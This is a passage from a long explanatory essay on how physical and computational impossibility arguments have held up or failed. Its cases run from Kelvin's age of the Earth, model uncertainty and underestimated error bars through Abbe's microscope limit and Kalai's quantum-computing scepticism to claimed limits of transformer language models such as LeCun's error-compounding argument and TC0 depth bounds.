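England, Molnar and Richter reject the lesson that simple physics should not be applied to something as complicated as the Earth. Perry's model was as simple as Kelvin's and gave an age of the right order of magnitude, so Kelvin's mistake was choosing the wrong simple physics. This seems correct, but it leaves the harder problem of how anyone could have chosen between the two models before there was an independent date. A physicist in 1895 could have used the geological evidence, since only Perry's model was compatible with it.

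Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning, used Kelvin's reasoning as a rare example of a good argument for a false conclusion. In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018), he explained that people should judge an argument separately from whether they like its conclusion. He wrote that Kelvin's "careful and multiply-supported lines of reasoning" against an Earth even 100 million years old all failed at once because nobody then knew about nuclear reactions.

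That explanation is right for the Sun, but nuclear reactions had almost nothing to do with the failure of the other two arguments, which both assumed that solid rock does not flow. Yudkowsky also makes the failure sound more surprising than it was, since Fisher and Perry had pointed out where the cooling argument might fail. Kelvin's 1862 limits allowed up to 400 million years, and he ruled out 100 million only later. Still, the 1862 paper makes a good argument in Yudkowsky's sense. Kelvin stated his premises, defended the doubtful ones and allowed for the errors he could estimate. In 1897 the ratio of his upper limit to his lower limit was a tenth of what it had been in 1862, although he had told Perry that the same evidence might allow 4,000 million years.

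## How much doubt should remain when the calculation is right but the model may be wrong?

Kelvin's range of 20 million to 400 million years allowed for errors in his data but not for a mistake in his model of the Earth's interior. Anyone who relies on a calculation like his has to estimate separately the chance that the model is wrong, which is called model uncertainty.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to do this. The three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were concerned with reports that put the chance of some catastrophe, such as an accident at a particle collider, at one in a billion or less. The scientists who write such a report can make mistakes, so their figure is only the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The chance that a reader needs is

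P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its chance if the argument is flawed.

The formula is a standard rule of probability, and the hard part is choosing the numbers. Ord and his colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If a report calls something impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but the total still includes any probability that comes from a flaw in the argument.

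### The formula applied to Kelvin

The numbers in this example are invented. Let X be an Earth older than 400 million years. Suppose that a geologist in 1862 thinks Kelvin's argument, if sound, leaves a 1 per cent chance of X. She is 90 per cent sure that it is sound, and if it is not, she thinks X as likely as not. Then

P(X) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.059

or about 6 per cent. Five of those six points come from the possibility that Kelvin's argument is flawed. The table shows how the answer changes with her confidence in the argument.

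| Chance that the argument is sound | Total chance of an Earth older than 400 million years | Part that comes from a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5.9 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 13.3 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25.5 per cent | 25 per cent |

The total cannot fall below the figure in the last column. Better thermometers and better melting experiments, such as Clarence King's work on diabase, can reduce only P(X | A). If they cut it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the total in the 90 per cent row falls from 5.9 to 5.1 per cent. If they cut it to one in a million, the total is still 5 per cent.

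The 50 per cent is the most debatable input. Kelvin would have chosen a lower figure, since he thought the Sun also ruled out a very old Earth. With 10 per cent instead, the total is 1.9 per cent, still nearly twice the figure inside the argument.

This doubt matters more once other evidence arrives. Suppose the geologist finds something in the strata that is ten times as likely if the Earth is older than 400 million years as if it is younger. If she had taken the 1 per cent at face value, she would now raise it to about 9 per cent. Starting from 5.9 per cent, she should raise it to about 39 per cent, and lower her confidence in Kelvin's argument from 90 to 64 per cent. If the argument makes an old Earth very improbable, evidence of an old Earth is also evidence against the argument. Geikie reasoned this way in 1892, without numbers.

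### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and his colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's law of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets matter to the path of an asteroid. The calculation works out what the model implies. An argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose, so

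P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculation is correct.

"Probing the Improbable" uses Kelvin as an example and classes his mistake as a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive decay. That is the popular explanation, but the fault was in his model of the cooling Earth. The theories he applied, Fourier's law of conduction and thermodynamics, are still in use, and his calculation was correct. His estimate of the Sun's age, however, was a failure of theory, since no theory available in 1862 could have explained fusion.

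The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, another of their examples, is a closer match to Kelvin's cooling calculation. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, a component of the fuel that supplied most of the energy.

Dividing the argument up also shows where checking would help. If the geologist gives Kelvin's theory a 99 per cent chance of being right, his model 92 per cent and his calculation 99 per cent, the product is about 90 per cent. Rechecking the arithmetic could raise it by at most one point. Most of the doubt comes from the assumptions about the Earth's interior, which Perry examined.

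Journal retractions give a rough estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and his colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which about 6 in 100,000 had been retracted. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

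### How often careful error ranges miss

Physicists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, as in 10 ± 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the measurement about 68 per cent of the time and more than 2.3 standard uncertainties away only 2 per cent of the time. Anyone can use later, better measurements to check whether errors occur at these rates.

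*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past estimates of constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. The economist Robin Hanson summarises the figures on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Of 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7 per cent fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2 per cent. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside the range was between 7 and 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

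Committees and reviewers derive recommended values for physical constants from many experiments, and the error bars are supposed to allow for every source of error. Yet for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light excluded the value now accepted, according to the US Climate Change Science Program's draft *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008). An error bar of one standard uncertainty should miss the true value about a third of the time, so this case alone proves little. But the draft describes similar histories for Planck's constant, the charge and mass of the electron, and Avogadro's number.

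In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. The table gives the shares of pairs that differed by more than two times and more than five times their combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | More than 2 units apart | More than 5 units apart |
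|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6 per cent | 0.00006 per cent |
| Medical research | 18 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Particle physics | 16 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Nuclear physics | 16 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| Fundamental constants | 22 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |

For the fundamental constants, five-unit disagreements were more than 100,000 times as common as the bell curve predicts. Some came from causes that nobody had considered. During the first five years of the LEP collider near Geneva, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson did not know that current leaking from nearby electric railways was disturbing the accelerator's magnetic field.

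Bailey also found that skill and experience help, within limits. The six national laboratories that had taken part in the most comparisons of physical standards, such as length and mass, reported uncertainties that came much closer to the bell curve. In chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, the same six did only slightly better than the rest.

Agreement between laboratories can also mislead. In Bailey's physics data, measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025) describes an error that lasted 14 years in a calibration service at the UK's National Physical Laboratory. An international comparison failed to reveal it because the standard passed between the laboratories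 behaved oddly and too few of the others could measure accurately enough. The error was too small to harm any customer.

Metrologists, who study measurement, call errors of this sort "dark uncertainty". According to *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019), it is the part of the uncertainty that becomes visible only when someone compares independent results and finds them scattered more widely than their stated uncertainties can explain. Newton's gravitational constant is the best-known example.

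Underestimated error bars are still a problem in cosmology. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, studied 163 values of the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, published between 1976 and 2019. Their chi-squared, which measures scatter relative to the error bars, was 580, when accurate error bars would give about 162. Wang, López-Corredoira and Wei (2023), in *The Hubble Tension Survey*, found the same problem in 216 values from 2012 to 2022. Cosmologists have been debating a gap of five standard uncertainties between two ways of measuring the constant, which on a bell curve would arise by chance about once in 1.7 million cases. Given the record of underestimated errors, Wang and his colleagues think this gap should be treated as roughly equivalent to one of three standard uncertainties, which would arise by chance about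 once in 370 cases.

Earlier scientists were just as sure of their error bars as cosmologists are now, according to *Hubble tensions* (2022), which is a reason to doubt that only past scientists were careless. Measured distances to other galaxies give this some support. *Evidence for possible systematic underestimation of uncertainties in extragalactic distances* (2021) found that the average reported uncertainty fell markedly from 2004 to 2018, while disagreements between measurements grew relative to that uncertainty. Two supernova distances to the same galaxy now differ on average by 2.85 times the reported uncertainty, whereas accurate error bars would give about 1.1. Kelvin's limits similarly became narrower without becoming more accurate.

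Forecasts miss by more than their stated uncertainty more often than measurements do. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes a curve that fits past errors better than the bell curve does. By that curve, a physical measurement has about a 25 per cent chance of being wrong by more than two standard uncertainties, and a projection of population or energy use has an almost 50 per cent chance. The bell curve gives 5 per cent for both. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they make many similar predictions and soon learn how each one turned out, which teaches them to judge their own reliability. Kelvin had no such feedback on his one estimate of the Earth's age, which nobody could check in his lifetime.

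This evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to impossibility arguments. First, most of the misses were small in absolute terms. The recommended speed of light was off by well under 0.1 per cent, while Kelvin's upper limit was off by a factor of 11. Second, nobody has counted the failures in a representative list of impossibility arguments. A count from memory would make such arguments look worse than they are, because famous failures are easier to remember than claims that held. Still, the measurements show that careful expert work with published error bars can contain unsuspected faults, at a rate nearer one in ten than one in a million.

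### Does the same doubt apply to everything?

Any argument might contain a mistake, including the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues say that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two doubts cancel out. They also allow for mistakes in their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

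More generally, the floor is the product of P(not A) and P(X | not A). Human fallibility in general affects only P(not A), and the floor stays low unless P(X | not A) is also high. Suppose an engineer calculates that a wheel with swinging weights cannot turn for ever, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she has made a slip. Even if she has, the wheel will still stop, because the reasons for expecting that do not depend on her sums, so the total chance of perpetual motion stays close to zero. By contrast, if Kelvin's argument was flawed, an Earth older than 400 million years was a serious possibility, and the strata gave some reason to believe in one.

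Independent arguments for the same conclusion also reduce the doubt. If each of two arguments has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 per cent. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, as Kelvin's arguments from the Earth's cooling and rotation did, that chance stays close to 10 per cent.

Physicists tried to build in this independence when they assessed the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. Ord and his colleagues describe the 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano as three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. First, several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate. Second, if it did not evaporate, it should be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays striking the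 Earth would already have revealed charged black holes. Third, if it could lose its charge, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The analysis is strong without that figure, which is too small for any chain of human reasoning to support reliably.

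The chance of an error in the argument can be far larger than the calculated risk. Physicists had earlier estimated a risk below two in a billion a year that another collider, at Brookhaven in New York, would destroy the Earth. Ord and his colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, and if each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. The argument relied on the Earth's long survival, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however often planets are destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a million million a year, so the flaw did not mean the collider was dangerous.

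Widening every error range in response would be a poor policy. One commenter on Hanson's post objected that exaggerated uncertainty also does harm, because it hides where the results cluster. William McGee's range for the age of the Earth, for example, was too wide to settle anything. A doubt can also be useful without being expressed as a number. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, use the history of measuring the speed of light to argue that scientists learn something by asking how a measurement might be wrong, even if they cannot quantify the answer. The invented percentages above are useful in a similar way, because they show which assumption the conclusion depends on.

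### Laws and lists of mechanisms

How much doubt should remain depends on what the impossibility argument rests on. A perpetual motion machine would have to create energy. Conservation of energy rules this out for every design, including those nobody has thought of, so adding a magnet or a hidden spring doesn't help.

Conservation of energy has also survived tests that it could have failed. In 1903 physicists found that radium gave off heat with no visible source, and they traced the energy to the inside of the atom. Around 1930 some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law in those cases. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried the missing energy away, and in 1956 physicists detected that particle, the neutrino.

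Kelvin's finding that the Earth cannot renew its own heat forever is the same kind of claim as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Convection and radioactivity did not overturn it, because convection only moves heat and uranium is used up like any other fuel. The Sun will likewise exhaust its hydrogen.

Kelvin's limits on the ages of the Sun and the Earth relied on lists of known mechanisms, and adding one more mechanism was enough to break either limit. Arguments that something is impossible are therefore much more vulnerable to an alternative nobody has thought of when they rely on such a list than when they rely on a physical law.

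An argument that rests on a well-tested law alone is easy to confuse with one that also depends on claims about which mechanisms are at work. Kelvin's age limits were of the second kind. He used well-tested laws, but he could not get a date from them without specifying the mechanisms. A claim that rests on a law alone is usually safer but less informative.

Even a well-tested law can be wrong, and it is most reliable under the conditions in which people have tested it. Nineteenth-century chemists weighed the products of many reactions and concluded that mass never changes, which was true to within the accuracy of their balances. But the Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of mass into sunlight every second, a source of energy that Kelvin did not know about.

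### Abbe's limit

Between a law and a list lies the limit on what a light microscope can resolve. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe, who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss, showed that a lens cannot separate details closer together than about

d = λ / (2n sin θ)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. Light is a wave, so even a perfect lens spreads the image of a point into a small blurred spot, and two points closer than d merge. For a very good oil-immersion lens, n sin θ is about 1.4. With green light of 550 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), d comes to about 200 nanometres. Most bacteria are larger than that, and proteins are far smaller.

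The formula is still correct for what it describes. One way past the limit was to use a shorter wavelength. The electron microscope did this in the 1930s with electrons, whose wavelength is thousands of times shorter than that of light. But electron microscopes usually need a specimen in a vacuum, so the limit still seemed to apply to living cells.

Abbe's argument, however, assumes that every point in the field of view shines at the same time. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed a way around this for specimens labelled with fluorescent dye. One laser beam makes a spot of dye glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches the dye off everywhere except near the centre of the spot. Both beams are as blurred as Abbe said they must be. But the stronger the second beam, the smaller the region that is still glowing, and its width is roughly

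d = λ / (2n sin θ √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the intensity of the second beam and Iₛ is the intensity that switches off a set fraction of the dye. If I is 24 times Iₛ, the square root equals 5 and the 200 nanometres become 40.

In 2006 Eric Betzig and colleagues used another method, switching on only a few dye molecules at a time so that the blurred spots did not overlap, then calculating the centre of each spot. If a spot has a spread of about 100 nanometres, a hundred photons are enough to locate its centre to within about 10 nanometres. Thousands of such pictures combine into a sharp image. Hell, Betzig and William Moerner, who had first detected single molecules by their absorption of light, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

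More than a century passed between Abbe's formula and these methods. The theory and the formula were right, but microscopists drew too broad a conclusion from them. Abbe had shown that light cannot be focused to a spot smaller than a certain size. They inferred that light could not reveal anything smaller, which would follow only if a microscope had to form its image in a single step. Hell could still use the limit to work out which assumption he had to break.

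### Gil Kalai and quantum computers

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that nobody will ever build a large working quantum computer. Unlike the disputes about the Earth and the microscope, this one is still going on.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, it would need vastly fewer steps than the best known methods on an ordinary computer. But qubits are easily disturbed, and the resulting errors ruin long calculations. In the 1990s theorists proved that many imperfect qubits can act together as one reliable "logical" qubit if the error rate is below a threshold and the errors are not too strongly correlated.

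Kalai disputes that real devices can meet these conditions. Quanta Magazine's *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018) traces his interest to a 2002 lecture series at Yale, where he noticed that the sceptical side was getting little attention. Boger's interview *Gil Kalai (Hebrew University / Reichman University)* (2026) sets out two arguments. The first is that noise may affect many qubits at once, which defeats error correction. The second, which Kalai bases on the theory of computation, is that small noisy devices are too weak to outperform ordinary computers. In *Why quantum computers cannot work*, Kalai adds that the noise depends systematically on what a device does, so the error rate of a general-purpose machine rises as it grows.

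He means his claim to hold for every design, as a law would. But he describes finding the exact laws of this noise as a challenge for mathematicians, so the claim is still a conjecture, and nobody has tested it the way people have tested the conservation of energy.

Most specialists disagree with Kalai. He debated the physicist Aram Harrow on a computer science blog from January to November 2012, and Harrow began a three-part rebuttal there with *Flying Machines of the 21st Century* (2012). *Quantum computers can work in principle*, a later post on *The Quantum Pontiff*, a blog that Harrow helps to run, goes further. It says that "there is no debate" and cites an expert consensus that large-scale quantum computing is possible in principle. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, accepts in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that a scalable machine that corrects its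 own errors is still a goal, but says that nothing learned so far rules it out.

Experiments have gone against Kalai so far. In 2019 Google claimed that a 53-qubit processor had outperformed any supercomputer on an artificial sampling problem. Kalai questioned the data, and other researchers later found much faster ways to do the task on ordinary computers. In the Hacker News discussion *The case against Google's claims of "quantum supremacy"*, one commenter quotes Aaronson's reply that several other groups have since reported similar experiments with good results. Another recalls Kalai's 2019 prediction that attempts to build a distance-5 surface code would fail. A surface code spreads one logical qubit over a grid of physical ones, and a distance-5 code can correct any two errors.

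If the commenter has reported the prediction correctly, it was wrong. Google published a working distance-5 code in 2023. In December 2024 it reported that the error rate of a logical qubit roughly halved each time the distance rose, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, as error-correction theory predicts. The same experiments also gave some support to Kalai's view. In a simpler kind of code that Google ran at larger sizes, bursts of errors that struck many qubits at once, about once an hour, limited the improvement. Engineers may be able to remove the cause, as physicists at LEP did after tracing the railway current, but Kalai's theory implies that correlated errors of some kind will always remain.

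As of 2026, Kalai has not changed his mind. In an interview transcript published by Quantum Computing Report, Boger asked him about Aaronson's view that each advance makes Kalai's argument less plausible. In his blog post *Three Interviews*, Kalai writes that if he is right, much of the effort in the field will reach a dead end, though he values the smaller problems it raises along the way.

The optimists' case also rests on a model, since the 1990s proofs assume a certain kind of noise. Kalai attacks that assumption much as Perry attacked Kelvin's, but he has more to prove. Perry needed only one possible Earth that Kelvin's model had left out, while Kalai has to show that every possible quantum device suffers from the noise he describes. The codes tested so far protect very few logical qubits, and factoring the numbers used in encryption would take more than a thousand, so his conjecture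 could still be right at larger sizes. It seems to deserve a low probability, which should fall further each time a larger code lowers the error rate as predicted.

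## Which arguments say current AI architectures cannot go further, and how have they fared?

Some researchers have argued that current AI systems will hit a limit because errors multiply in long texts, or because the network does only a fixed amount of work for each word. Others have argued that human behaviour is too hard to learn from examples, or that training text will run out. Still others have pointed to reasoning tests that the systems failed. So far the systems have gone past most of the predicted limits, but some of the mathematics in these arguments is correct, and at least one of the claimed limits still holds.

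### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe how one works in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds to each token's list a weighted mix of the lists for the tokens up to that point, with more weight on the relevant ones. A second step then transforms each list separately. The network uses the last token's final list to compute which tokens are likely to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation.

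A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. To multiply two long numbers, for example, a model can write down the partial products and then add them. Each step goes back into the model's input, so the text serves as working memory, and the total computation grows with the length of the text. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained what they call reasoning models to write long chains of thought.

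### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and until 2025 the chief AI scientist at Meta, has made the best-known argument against autoregressive models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called them "doomed". Let e be the probability that the next token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

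P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01 per cent chance. Better training makes e smaller, but the chance of being right still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last matters most, and LeCun's definition of an error hides it. If an error means permanently leaving the set of correct answers, recovery is impossible by definition. But a text that corrects its own slip has not left that set, so ordinary slips do not count as errors, and nobody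 knows how large e is. If an error means any slip, e is easier to measure, but a slip no longer has to ruin the answer. The argument works only if errors are as frequent as ordinary slips and also impossible to recover from.

Miranda suggests an alternative in which the text is either on track or off track at each token, with some chance of getting back on track. The table applies this to LeCun's example, using an error rate of 0.1 per cent throughout and invented recovery rates.

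| Chance per token of recovering from an error | On track after 1,000 tokens | On track after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (LeCun's formula) | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 per cent | 91 per cent |

With any recovery, the probability levels off instead of falling to zero. This model suits a task where only the final answer matters, such as a sum, but not a legal document in which every sentence has to be right. Miranda proposed fitting both models to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, using a program to check each step, but had not yet done so.

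Soon after the argument appeared, people replied that models can correct themselves. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. At the time, models could in principle do this but did not usually do so. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois found that models asked to review their own answers, with no outside feedback, often made them worse.

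Models with long chains of thought do better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model by rewarding little more than correct final answers. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and change its approach. But the skill remained uneven. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui tested 14 models, mostly without such training, by planting mistakes in their own output. On average they failed to fix nearly two-thirds of the mistakes that they could fix when the same text came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models seem to have had the ability without using it.

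Errors that depend on earlier ones can also accumulate faster than independent errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors accumulated faster than LeCun's formula predicts on repetitive tasks with only one right continuation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of how this could happen, in which every earlier error left in the text raises the chance of the next one. The error rate at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with no earlier mistakes and c measures how much earlier mistakes matter. With q at 0.1 per cent and c at 0.01, the rate reaches 2 per cent by step 300. The equation is only an illustration, since nobody has fitted q and c to data. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats an early error as one that the model cannot roll back by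 itself. A model indeed cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write a correction after it.

Another reply is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text into a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and a large remainder that grammar and context make easy to predict. If k of the n tokens are key, then

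P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If key tokens always make up 9 per cent of the text, a share the paper takes from a study of natural language, doubling the length doubles their number and the decay is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions, which is plausible, but they have no measurements of their own.

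The clearest counterexample uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers at Cognizant's AI laboratory reported that a system built on a small language model had made every move correctly. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer had come up several more times than any other.

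Voting can make this work because errors become much rarer as the required lead grows. Suppose the model picks a wrong move 1 time in 100. If the system waits until one answer leads by k votes, the chance that a wrong answer wins is at most about (0.01/0.99)ᵏ. With a lead of three, that is about one in a million per move, and the system would complete the whole puzzle about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it is about one in a hundred million, and the system would complete the puzzle 99 per cent of the time. Each extra vote in the required lead therefore allows a puzzle about 100 times longer at the same success rate.

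The system had advantages that most tasks don't offer. The researchers supplied the strategy, the task divided into tiny steps, and every call started from a clean description of the current position, so old mistakes did not accumulate in the text. Voting also works only if the model makes different mistakes on different tries. If it has learned a false fact, every vote will repeat it, as Arbuzov and colleagues also point out. Still, LeCun's formula applied to any autoregressive system, and this one went a hundred times further than his 10,000-token example without a new kind of network.

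LeCun has kept his conclusion but no longer relies on the formula as he did. His September 2025 seminar, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), still showed it, with the words "assuming independence of errors" added. The text of his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), does not contain it. In 2024 he had listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models were not good for. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs written in ordinary language. In 2026 LeCun asked why AI can write code and win the Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table.

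His own proposal also feeds predictions back in. He wants systems built around a "world model", which predicts the results of an action, and his slides describe planning by applying that model autoregressively, step by step. He expects errors to matter less because the model would predict a simplified summary of the situation and leave out unpredictable detail. That may be true, but it means that autoregression alone is not enough to make a system fail.

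### Can a network of fixed depth reason?

In his 2024 slides, LeCun also objected that a language model is weak because it performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Computer scientists have formalized this objection in theorems. A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten tokens long or a million, and some problems seem to need more sequential steps as their inputs get longer.

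One example is following a ball under five cups as someone lists a thousand swaps. The obvious method is to track the cups one swap at a time, with each step depending on the last. A transformer that answers immediately has to do all of this in a fixed number of layers. Theorists have proved that such a transformer, with numbers of realistic precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, where the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length and a gate may test whether most of its inputs are 1. Multiplying two numbers is in this class, but following the cups is thought to be outside it.

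The theorem has two qualifications. First, nobody has proved that the harder problems lie outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Almost all specialists believe that it does not. Second, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a million swaps in about 20 rounds. Large models have dozens of layers, so the theorem does not rule out quick answers to problems of ordinary size.

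In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that when a transformer can write intermediate tokens before answering, the number of those tokens limits what it can compute, much as running time limits an ordinary computer. The table gives their main results for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
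| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Following n swaps of five cups |
| About n² | More, including some problems about networks | Finding whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solving a system of linear equations |

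The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find out what is at a given place on the machine's tape, the transformer looks back through its text for the last time the machine was there. With no limit on the number of tokens it writes, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of this for the kind of attention that real models use.

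The theorem about immediate answers still holds, but since 2024 the leading systems have not had to answer immediately. It covers a model that answers in a single pass, much as Abbe's limit covers a microscope that forms its image in a single step. It still matters for systems that must reply quickly or cheaply, but it is now about how much computation an answer takes. Theorists are proving how many tokens a model must write to solve particular problems.

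The positive results show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them, and some of the proofs use idealised forms of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Real models also have a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta conclude that connecting these proofs to the behaviour of trained models is still a central challenge for the field.

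### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues argued more generally in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no feasible method can produce human-like AI by learning from data, whatever the design of the network. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect access to examples of human behaviour and her choice of learning method, and argued that she would still fail.

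*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, sets out the formal problem. The engineer can draw samples, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour that suits it. She must find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds suitably more often than random guessing would. The requirement is

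chance of a suitable response ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that suits situation s, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours suit a situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows too fast for any realistic computer. They did so by showing that a solution would also solve another problem already known to be hard.

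Because the target is low, the result seems to rule out even a poor imitation of a person. But a problem is intractable in this sense if no efficient method solves every case, and the proof lets the samples follow any pattern, including patterns designed to defeat learning. Guerzhoy objects that the paper gives no reason to think human behaviour follows such a pattern, and people are far more predictable than the worst case.

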